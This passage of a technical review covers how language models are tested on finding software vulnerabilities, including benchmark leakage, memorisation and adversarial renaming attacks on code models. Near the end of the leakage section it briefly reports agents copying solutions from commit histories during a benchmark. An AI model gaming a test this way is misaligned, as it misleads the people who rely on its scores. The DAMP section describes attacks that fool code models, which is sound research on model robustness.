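To test the judge, people decided whether each of 400 reports described the known flaw. The table shows how often two automatic methods agreed with them:

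| Model that wrote the reports | Accepting every report | Matching against the chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

A method that accepts every report is right only when the report is, so its accuracy implies that about two thirds of Qwen3.5-27B's reports did not describe the known flaw. Matching reports against the chain is more accurate but still misjudges about one in four. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge's verdicts with human ones, the four models kept the same ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

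ChainVul also ignores reports that don't match the known flaw, so a model isn't penalized for finding a different real flaw. But false alarms don't lower the model's score either.

### Results for four models and two agents

Sun and colleagues gave the models 300 of the samples, each in its vulnerable and fixed versions. They measured F1 and paired accuracy, the share of samples in which a model reports the known flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one.

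In samples where the chain added code to the context, all four models did better than when they saw only the code that the fix changed. F1 rose by 7.5 to 13.0 points and paired accuracy by 5.9 to 15.8. Even with the extra code, three of the four models did worse on these samples than on flaws whose relevant code was all in one place. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both.

The benefit also depended on the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 gained little on wrong calculations, which a reader can often recognize from one operation. It gained more on flaws such as using memory after the program has released it, where the release and the later use may be far apart.

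The two agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, could search the whole project. Each ran with GPT-5.5 and with the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hiding all the irrelevant code from them barely improved their results, which suggests they were already finding most of what they needed. In 100 samples, the agents had opened 95.6% of the key statements for the flaws they detected and 87.2% for those they missed. So when they missed a flaw, they had usually looked at the faulty code and failed to recognize the problem.

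The weaker model did better as an agent than when it received the same code in a prompt, scoring 11.7 points higher on F1 and 15.0 points higher on paired accuracy. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse as an agent, by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

### Why extra context can help or hurt

An April 2026 study seems to contradict ChainVul. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, took 509 known flaws in C, C++ and Python and showed four inexpensive models the vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions that each model flagged. Each cell compares results on the same functions:

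| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Extra context lowered the share in seven of the eight comparisons. The drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 Mini with callees and GPT-5 Mini with callers. In C, the extra code also roughly doubled the prompt length.

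Lira and colleagues acknowledge that every function in this test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. A lower share of flagged functions could mean that the extra code made vulnerabilities harder for the model to detect, or that the model became less likely to flag any code, which would improve its results on safe functions. The study can't separate the two explanations because it tested no safe functions, whereas ChainVul's scores include the fixed versions.

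The choice of code matters too. Lira and colleagues added functions because they were next to the target in the program's calls, and in the null pointer example 66 of the 67 neighbours are irrelevant. ChainVul added code because it helped to cause the flaw, so both results can be right. But Sun and colleagues used the fix and the CVE entry to choose the code, and someone looking for an unknown flaw has neither. Their gains show how much the right context helps if a detector can find it. They didn't test the models with all callers and callees added, so neither study compares the two kinds of context directly.

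Sun and Meng (2026) tested whether their system, DREA, can choose useful context without knowing the answer. A strong model, the planner, guesses what might be wrong and has a smaller model look for specific evidence in the project. The smaller model returns a short summary, and the planner either revises its guess or gives a verdict.

In one case, a Python function, `publish`, checks a user's permission to publish before publishing a draft. The check looks adequate but doesn't test whether the user may publish that particular draft. Related functions pass the draft to the same check, but `publish` doesn't, and the default rule lets any user publish.

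Sun and Meng used 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner:

| What the model could use | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function | 39% | 32% | 19% | 0.07 |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% | 0.16 |
| The project, searching by itself | 73% | 64% | 24% | 0.09 |
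| The project, through DREA | 80% | 45% | 42% | 0.35 |

Access to the whole project mostly made the single agent flag more functions, including fixed ones. It collected about 442,000 tokens per function, compared with 88,000 for DREA's planner, so too much raw code may have contributed to the problem. With two other planners, DREA raised the share of correct pairs from 26% to 34% and from 21% to 30%. These gains could partly be chance, since the test had only 100 pairs.

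The planners often flagged a vulnerable function correctly but gave a wrong explanation. GPT-4.1 checked the explanations against the CVE entries and fixes. On 50 sample cases, it agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94%. It judged that DeepSeek-V3.2 had the right explanation for only 36 of the 80 vulnerable functions it flagged through DREA. Across the three planners, with and without DREA, 26% to 55% of correct flags had flawed explanations.

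Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, also found that giving a model selected context works better than letting it explore freely. They looked for logic flaws, where each line works as written but the program lacks something, such as a permission check. Antaeus ranks the functions most likely to matter, gives the model the relevant definitions and a summary of the project, and drops any concern that applies equally to similar code elsewhere in the project. On 35 projects with one confirmed flaw each, it found 20 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4. Agents that explored the projects freely found substantially fewer than Antaeus did with Opus 4.7, at a similar cost.

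### Tests graded by running the program

When a model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, nobody needs to judge its explanation. Such tests are hard to build. Nong and colleagues cite estimates that 78.9% of flaws with CVE entries have no public working proof, and they describe a benchmark that started from 448 CVE entries and ended with 23 usable cases.

CyberGym avoids much of this work by using flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Its 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects. An agent gets a description of the flaw and the project as it was before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input should make the old version fail but not the fixed one.

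Scores on *CyberGym* have risen quickly. In the benchmark's first tests in 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning solved 22.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%. By November 2026, scores above 80% had become common on this and similar tests, according to the Chinese news article *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (机器之心, 2026).

The description tells the agent what is wrong, so CyberGym measures how well an agent can reproduce a known flaw rather than find one. CyberGym also had agents search current code without a description, and they found 35 previously unknown flaws and 17 incomplete fixes.

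ExploitGym, a follow-up, measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. According to Anthropic, it covers 898 flaws that developers have since patched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, scored 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest range. A range tests many skills together, so the result doesn't show how well either model reviews source code.

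DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automated systems on both finding and fixing vulnerabilities in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems had to find them, prove them with an input and write fixes. The finalists found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws besides the planted ones. The systems used models that are now more than a year old.

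Tests of this kind favour flaws that produce a visible failure, such as a crash or an illegal memory access. The missing check in `publish` lets the program publish the wrong person's draft without any such failure, so a test could detect it only with a rule about who may publish what.

### AI-found flaws in real software

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

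| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reviewers checked only a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warned them that the reports might include false positives.

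VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has criticized the project. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in the two months since September's figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the criticism and Anthropic's explanation from October that its capacity for human review was the bottleneck.

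KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 findings have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The figure of 629 includes every finding for which a patch appeared after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. Even by the larger count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. That rate is weak evidence about whether the other reports are correct, because many of them are recent and volunteers maintain much open-source software.

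Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer program, are more informative about quality. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were confirmed as low severity and nine were awaiting assessment. VulnCheck uses this to question the 94.2% figure. But that figure covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates as valid, as KIberblick points out. Curl is also a single project. Together, the two results suggest that the review removes many false alarms and that maintainers who receive unreviewed reports have to filter these out themselves.

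### Why weak paired scores and real finds are compatible

In the paired test, the best language model had a net score of about 0.2, yet similar models have found thousands of real flaws. Both can be true because a search can ignore most of the code it examines, and checking its findings can remove most of the mistakes.

A model that flags 20% of vulnerable functions and 10% of all others, including fixed versions, would have a net score of 0.1 on pairs. In a project with 100,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, it would flag 20 vulnerable functions and 9,990 safe ones. A developer who read all the warnings would find about one real flaw in every 500.

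Now suppose an agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw and reports only those where the program fails. If it succeeds for half of the real flaws, the developer gets ten reports, nearly all of them correct. The model still judges individual functions as poorly as before. The 9,990 false alarms take computing time, but the developer never sees most of them. A few would still be reported, for example because the agent had called a function in a way that the real program never does.

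A check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding it at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Without a check, the 50 attempts would mainly add false alarms, and nobody could tell which attempt had succeeded.

A paired test also counts the flaws a model misses. In this example, it would count the 80 of 100 vulnerable functions that the model failed to flag. Anthropic's ledger lists only the flaws the search found, and nobody knows how many remain in the same projects. A long list of confirmed flaws therefore doesn't mean that a model can tell a developer whether `copy_first` is safe.

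## Duplicated code, leaked test data and memorisation

A model can also classify `copy_first` correctly because it trained on another labelled copy of the function. Programmers often paste functions and whole files from other projects, keep several versions of one file, and store the libraries they use next to their own code. Tools also generate many files that differ only in a few values. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 400 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct ones, even though it left out forks (projects that start as a full copy of another).

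When copies of a file end up in both the training and test sets, a model's measured score is a mixture:

measured score = (1 − d) × score on new files + d × score on copied files

Suppose 24% of test files have a copy in the training set, and a model is right 40% of the time on new files and 90% of the time on copied ones. Its measured score is 0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 90% = 52%, but a programmer who uses it on new code gets the right answer 40% of the time.

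### How common near copies were

Dataset builders usually delete exact copies, but this leaves files that differ only in a comment or a few lines. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for such near copies in ten collections of code that researchers had used for machine learning. The search compared the names and literals in each pair of files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

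J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two files counted as copies if the similarity between their sets of distinct names was above 0.8, and also above 0.7 when repeated names counted separately. For example, two files with ten distinct names each have a similarity of 9/11 ≈ 0.82 if they share nine names, and 8/12 ≈ 0.67 if they share eight. Allamanis checked 200 of the pairs that met both thresholds, and all were real copies, though this doesn't show how many copies the search missed.

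These are the results for six of the ten collections. The last column assumes a random split with 40% of the files in the test set:

| Collection | Surplus copies, share of all files | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java, one function per file) | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| JavaScript-150k | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java-large | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| C#-19, used for variable misuse | 10.6% | 11.7% |
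| Python-150k, the source of Py150-Great | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Java-small | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Allamanis then trained existing models on data with the copies left in and tested them twice, with and without the test files that had a copy in training:

| Task and model | Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method naming, code2vec | F1 | 50.98 | 44.71 |
| Variable naming, JsNice | Accuracy | 55.04% | 34.44% |
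| Completing names in code, PHOG | Accuracy | 61.43% | 48.94% |
| Completing text literals, PHOG | Accuracy | 43.89% | 25.62% |
| Writing documentation, Seq2Seq | BLEU | 13.86 | 12.32 |

Performance dropped most on names and literals because many of them are rare, and a rare name is hard to predict unless the model has seen the same file before. Duplication also affects models that aren't neural networks, such as JsNice and PHOG. In a separate test of a simple neural code-completion model, accuracy on names was 17.7% with copies and 8.6% without.

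Making that neural model larger widened the gap. A comparison on duplicated data can therefore favour the larger of two models just because it memorises more. Allamanis recommends including a baseline that only looks up the most similar training example. If the baseline does surprisingly well, the data probably contain copies.

Variable misuse was an exception. Only 0.5% of the test points in C#-19 were duplicates, because most of the copied files were generated automatically and contained few variables to confuse. Duplication therefore can't explain much of the difference between inserted and real bugs on that task.

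### Splitting by file, by project or by date

The number of duplicates shared between the training and test sets depends on how researchers split the data. Allamanis found that when Java-large is split randomly by file, 24.1% of the test files have a copy in the training set, compared with 8.9% when it is split by project, as in code2seq. Some copies remain because programmers also copy code between projects.

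Splitting by date means training on older code and testing on newer code, which matches how people use a finished tool. Like a split by project, it doesn't remove copies, since a developer can paste an old function into a new file. The dataset builder still has to search for near copies after either kind of split.

The best split depends on what the tool is for. If a company trains a naming tool on its own code and uses it on the same projects, a split by file, with copies removed, is a reasonable test. Copies can belong in the test if the tool is meant to recognize code from its training data. For example, people use JsNice to restore readable names in compressed JavaScript, which often contains well-known libraries.

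Nong and colleagues found that leakage between training and testing was possible in 90 vulnerability datasets and was not addressed in 49 of them.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Removing copies makes a test fairer but doesn't show how much a model memorises. Rabin and colleagues measured memorisation by giving models labels they could only memorise. They corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples, trained a model on each version, and compared the learning curves, which show the score after each stage of training.

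In one experiment on memorisation, researchers corrupted the training data and left the test data unchanged. For method naming, they replaced a method's name with a randomly chosen one. For variable misuse, they labelled faulty functions as correct and correct functions as having an error at a random place. For code search framed as a yes-or-no question, they flipped the label. Nothing in a method's body predicts a random name, so a model that gets those names right in training has memorised them.

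| Model and training data | Parameters | Parameters per example, approx. | What happened as wrong labels increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 256 million | 370 | Training score stayed almost the same |
| code2seq, Java-small | 16 million | 23 | Training score fell steadily |
| GREAT, Py150-Great | 26 million | 15 | Training score fell, and the model stopped finding bugs at 75% |
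| CodeBERT, code search in Ruby | 125 million | 1,300 | Training score approached the same point |

Rabin and colleagues think code2vec fitted the wrong labels because it had far more parameters than the task needed. The table fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because they ran every model at its default size and the models differ in other ways. For example, code2seq writes names one word at a time, which may make a random name harder to store. Allamanis's experiment changed only the size of one model, so it is better evidence that larger models memorise more.

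At 75% corruption and above, all three variable-misuse models (GREAT, an ordinary Transformer and a gated graph network) classified every function as correct. The labels explain much of this. At 75%, three quarters of the faulty functions and a quarter of the correct ones have the label "correct". The remaining correct functions are labelled with invented errors, but these are scattered over so many positions that no single position is as likely as "no bug". A model that can't memorise the labels therefore does best by never reporting a bug.

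Code search behaved differently when 100% of the labels were flipped, because reversing every yes-or-no answer leaves the task consistent. CodeBERT learned the reversed task as easily as the original. The task is hardest when 50% of the labels are flipped, because the labels then carry no information.

### What the gap between training and test scores hides

The usual sign of memorisation is a model that scores much higher on its training data than on its test data. Rabin and colleagues found no regular relation between the size of this gap and the share of wrong labels. Some models scored higher in testing than in training, probably because the test labels were clean. code2vec's test scores fell only a little, although it had memorised a great deal. The gap is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a dataset's labels.

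A more useful check is to corrupt part of the training labels and train again. If the training curve hardly changes, the model has enough capacity to memorise whatever it is given, and its good training score on the original data is weak evidence that it learned a rule. The drawback is that the model has to be trained several times.

Rabin and colleagues also corrupted the code instead of the labels. Deleting a random statement from each method made almost no difference, which suggests that the models needed only a few tokens. Planting clues to the answer did far more damage. For variable misuse, they replaced the wrong variable with "BUGGY" and the right one with "TARGET". When every training example contained these clues, training scores were almost perfect at once, while scores on ordinary code fell to about chance. The models had learned a spurious feature rather than memorised individual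 examples, and again the training score did not reveal the problem.

### Measuring the spread of loss

On clean data, a model soon learns most of its training examples, and only a few hard ones keep a high loss. On data with random labels, nearly every example is hard, so the losses are more alike. Rabin and colleagues measured this difference with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For n examples with losses L₁ to Lₙ:

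G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Lᵢ)

The numerator sums over every pair of examples in both orders. G is 0 if all losses are equal and approaches 1 if one example in a large set has all the loss.

Take four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6. They add up to 4. The six differences between them are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.4, which add up to 10.6, or 21.2 when each pair counts twice. Therefore

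G = 21.2 / (2 × 4 × 4) ≈ 0.66

Losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 also add up to 4, so the average loss is the same. But the differences add up to only 1.4, so G = 2.8/32 ≈ 0.09.

In most experiments with wrong labels, G fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and models whose G rose more during training usually performed better. The gated graph network's G dropped late in training, along with its accuracy.

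This measure has exceptions too. For code2vec, G was nearly the same at every level of corruption, so it failed for the model that memorised most. When Rabin and colleagues planted clues in the code, G rose because examples with a clue became easy and the others did not. A high G therefore shows that many examples are easy for a model, but possibly for the wrong reason. G also has no fixed threshold, so a researcher can use it to compare versions of one dataset but not to tell how many of the original labels were wrong.

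### When pre-training data contain the test

Pre-trained models add a source of leakage that a careful split can't remove. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder were pre-trained on CodeSearchNet, and *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this collection shares code with five datasets used for fine-tuning and testing. The overlap threatened the test results most when fine-tuning changed only a small part of the network.

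*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of code tasks in which training on test questions and their answers substantially affected models that were only prompted, but had little effect on models that were then fine-tuned. General language models used with a prompt are therefore the most vulnerable to contamination.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how test-data leakage can affect vulnerability detection results by adding part of the test set to the fine-tuning data of a CodeT5+ model. Adding 20% of the test functions raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and the gain was almost proportional to the amount of test data added.

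### How much has leaked

The surest way to find leaked tests is to search the training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) did this for StarCoder, a family of code models with public pre-training data. It compared that data with 83 software engineering benchmarks, about 1.7 trillion pairs of samples. A fast method that compares short fingerprints of each text found 6,643 likely matches, and two people examined each one.

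On average, only 4.8% of samples in Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++ had leaked into the training data. But leakage varied widely between benchmarks. All of QuixBugs, a small set of buggy programs, had leaked, as had 55.7% of BigCloneBench, a collection of copied code. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B solved leaked problems on the first try 4.9 times as often as the others. Part of this difference may arise because popular problems are more likely to leak and may also be easier.

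Developers of most large models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test for leakage by prompting the model. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. Evertz and colleagues consider this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here, but having seen a function in training can improve a model's results on it even if the model can't reproduce it.

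Newer models can reproduce some benchmark answers from memory. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a Python project. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task to elicit memorised details. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was not in the task description. Repeated questioning can evidently reveal memorised material that the single prompt used by Evertz and colleagues might miss.

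Other methods look for statistical traces of contamination. The simplest checks whether a model predicts the test text unusually well, and others change a few words and see whether its predictions get much worse. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that most of these methods fail on models trained with a single pass over a huge dataset. A newer method, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence changes after it sees other examples from the same benchmark. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), a CoDeC score above 80% is strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% suggests there is none, and a score in between needs a comparison with other models.

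### Did leakage raise vulnerability scores?

For vulnerability detection, most direct checks have found little effect. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight language models on 628 samples of Linux kernel code from before 2025 and 206 from 2025. Average accuracy was 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones, counting a refusal to decide as an error. Models they fine-tuned on public datasets that covered some of the same flaws had no consistent advantage on those flaws. In 84% of the apparent overlaps, the training data held nothing the model could use, for example because the vulnerable function was missing.

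Most of these models were small, and none did much better than guessing, so the result may not apply to stronger models. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence on this. Five leading models made about as many reasoning errors on flaws collected after their training as on older flaws.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes three checks for memorisation in agents that filter false alarms from a bug finder. Given only the name of a test case, the models guessed its label correctly 49.8% to 51.6% of the time. None of the 15,636 agent logs contained a statement that the agent had seen the test before. The agent still reached an F1 of 95.5% on code from 10 to 12 months after the models' training. The last check is the most convincing, because a model can remember code without remembering its file name or revealing this in a log.

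*CVE-Factory* (2026) reports clearly lower scores when agents repaired flaws published after a model's release. On these, Qwen3-Coder took 10.3 steps on average to make its first successful edit, compared with 6.4 on older flaws. The agents' logs suggest that the models found the right place sooner in older projects because they were familiar with them, not because they had memorised the fixes. That familiarity is useful in real work on well-known software, but it makes the score a poor guide to how an agent would do on a company's private code.

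### Newer tests and private tests

The most common remedy is to test on flaws published after the model's training cutoff. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test set into "risky" flaws, published before the cutoff, and "clean" ones, published after it. It reports F1 for all flaws and for the clean ones alone, so readers can see how far the older flaws raise the score.

A model may have seen a test sample even if the flaw was reported after its training cutoff. The vulnerable function may have been public for years before the report, and projects often publish the fix before the CVE entry appears. Newer samples can also contain different kinds of flaws. Zibaeirad and Vieira's older samples cover 74 types of weakness and their 2025 samples only 19, so a change in score between them could reflect difficulty as well as memorisation. Part of the clean set also goes out of date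 with each new model, because its training data is more recent.

Benchmark builders can also keep tests out of training data. OpenAI recommends putting public tests behind a password and including canary strings, unusual markers that developers can search for when they filter training data. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them. OpenAI also favours tests that experts write and keep private, but outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or unfair questions.

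A replacement for a contaminated test can have faults of its own. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests, for example, required details that the task description didn't mention.

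Agents can also find answers while taking a test. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Using tests dated after a model's training doesn't prevent this. Testers also have to remove later commits and block web access.

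In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) avoided existing benchmarks and judged their system by the previously unknown flaws it found in current software. No model can have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. But such a test, like Anthropic's ledger, can't show how many flaws a system missed, and two systems are comparable only if they search the same version of the same code.

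## Rewriting a program without changing its meaning

Testing on newer code lowers the chance that a model has seen the answer, but it doesn't show what the model relies on. One way to find out is to rewrite a program without changing what it does and run the model again. If `copy_first` is unsafe, it is still unsafe after such a meaning-preserving rewrite, so a model that judges what the code does should give the same answer.

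This is the original function:

```c
void copy_first(char *dst, char *src, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

The next version renames `src`, swaps the `for` loop for a `while` loop and adds a variable that nothing uses:

```c
void copy_first(char *dst, char *var0, int n) {
    char *unused = "";
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        dst[i] = var0[i];
        i++;
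    }
}
```

Other common rewrites reorder two independent statements, replace a `switch` with a chain of `if` statements, or insert comments. All of them need care. If the loop contained a `continue`, the `while` version would skip `i++` and might never end. Renaming a function breaks the program unless its callers change too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) changes only names that the given code defines, and checks that the rest of the syntax tree stays the same.

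Researchers can apply rewrites at random or by a fixed rule to measure how stable a model is on average, which matters to a programmer who tidies up some code and expects the tool to keep working. They can also use a program to search many rewrites for one that changes the model's answer. This measures the worst case, which matters if someone is trying to hide a flaw from a detector.

### How often ordinary rewrites change a predicted name

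Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, applied six rewrites to the test methods of the three Java datasets, one place at a time, which gave 2.8 million rewritten methods. They trained code2vec, code2seq and a gated graph network to predict method names, and counted how often the predicted name differed from the one for the original method:

| Rewrite | code2vec | code2seq | Gated graph network |
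|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Swap a `for` loop and a `while` loop | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Reorder two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Add an unused string | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Replace a `switch` with `if` statements | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Reverse a true-or-false variable and its uses | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |

The graph network was the most stable on four of the six rewrites. It did worst when a rewrite added or replaced nodes in its graph. Rabin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant nodes crowd out useful information because the network passes messages for only a few rounds.

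These percentages overstate how fragile the models are, because most of the changed predictions went from one wrong name to another. Renaming one variable in Java-large methods changed code2vec's prediction for 42% of the methods, but for 37% of all the methods, neither the old nor the new prediction matched the programmer's name. Across all the rewrites, about 23% of code2vec's correct names became wrong, compared with 20% for code2seq and under 5% for the graph network.

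F1 can stay almost the same even when many individual predictions change. Adding an unused string to the Java-large methods changed 31% of the names code2vec predicted but lowered its F1 only from 37.65 to 36.27. Rabin and colleagues found no clear relation between the share of changed names and the loss in F1.

Training on more data made code2vec less sensitive to renaming. Renaming a variable changed its predictions for 55% of methods when it had trained on Java-small and 42% when it had trained on Java-large. In Java-large methods with at least four variables, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 46% of code2vec's predictions, and renaming three quarters changed 57%. For the graph network, the share of changed predictions stayed between 33% and 36%.

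### Searching for the worst name

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) searched for the names that most harm a model's predictions. Their method, DAMP, keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss, the reverse of training.

A name can't change by a small amount the way a number can, so DAMP represents it as a list v with one entry for every known name, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. It then calculates how the loss L for the correct answer y would change with each entry, and takes a step of size η in the direction that raises the loss:

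v′ = v + η ∇ᵥL(v, y)

The name with the largest entry in v′ replaces the old one throughout the method. If the prediction doesn't change, DAMP tries other high-scoring names or takes another step. To force a particular wrong answer z, it lowers the loss for z instead:

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥL(v, z)

In one example, code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for a sorting method, with a probability of 98.54%. After DAMP renamed the method's variable `array` to `ttypes`, code2vec predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%.

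Yefet and colleagues attacked only predictions that were correct to begin with. For comparison, they tried random names, with as many attempts as DAMP had. The table shows how many predictions became wrong:

| Model and task | Rewrite | DAMP | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, method naming | Rename one variable | 94.0% | 65.9% |
| code2vec, method naming | Add one unused variable | 78.2% | 45.1% |
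| Gated graph network, variable misuse | Rename one unrelated variable | 42.0% | 3.8% |
| GNN-FiLM, variable misuse | Rename one unrelated variable | 16.5% | 4.4% |

GNN-FiLM is a graph network in which each message depends on both of the nodes it connects. For variable misuse, the attack renamed a variable that was neither the correct choice nor the wrong one it was meant to produce. For example, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in one method made the gated graph network fill a blank in another method with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. The code would still compile, but it would have a real bug.

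The graph networks almost always withstood random names, so testing only with random names would have made them look safe. The gap between the average and the worst case is also wide for code2vec. In Rabin and colleagues' data, a single neutral name such as `var0` turned about 17% of its correct method-name predictions on Java-large into wrong ones. However, an attacker using DAMP needs access to the model or a similar one, and Yefet and colleagues found little evidence that an attack on one model works on another.

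They also tried several defences on code2vec. Training it without variable names made it immune to variable renaming, but its F1 was 90.4 on methods where the ordinary model scored 100. Another defence finds the variable name that fits worst with the other names in the method and hides it if the mismatch is too large. This kept F1 at 97.9 and withstood 74% of renaming attacks by an attacker who did not know about the defence.

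### When a changed answer is reasonable

Variable names are legitimate evidence of what a method should be called, so a model isn't necessarily wrong about what the code does if its prediction changes when variables are renamed. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped people find certain defects faster and misleading cues gave them a wrong first impression.

That excuse doesn't cover every case. In an example from Rabin and colleagues, code2vec correctly named a method `compareTo`, but after they renamed its parameter `other` to `var0`, it predicted `getCount`. The body still called `compareTo` on another object and stored the result in `compareAppIds`, so most programmers would have had no trouble naming it.

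Misleading names are a better test than missing ones, because a careful reader can notice that they conflict with the code. Shen and colleagues compared ordinary names with neutral placeholders and with names taken from an unrelated function. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and several smaller models on tasks including code search. Performance generally fell with less informative names and fell further with misleading ones, which often pulled the answers towards what they suggested. Special prompts and fine-tuning did not remove the effect. Names mattered less when the models had to infer a variable's type and the nearby code already showed it.

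In *When Names Disappear* (2025), GPT-4o recognized a program as the game Minesweeper from the original code, but described it line by line once the names were gone. That is reasonable, since the model had less information. But models also got worse at predicting a program's output, which shouldn't require names because it depends only on the operations the program performs.

### Changing the meaning as well

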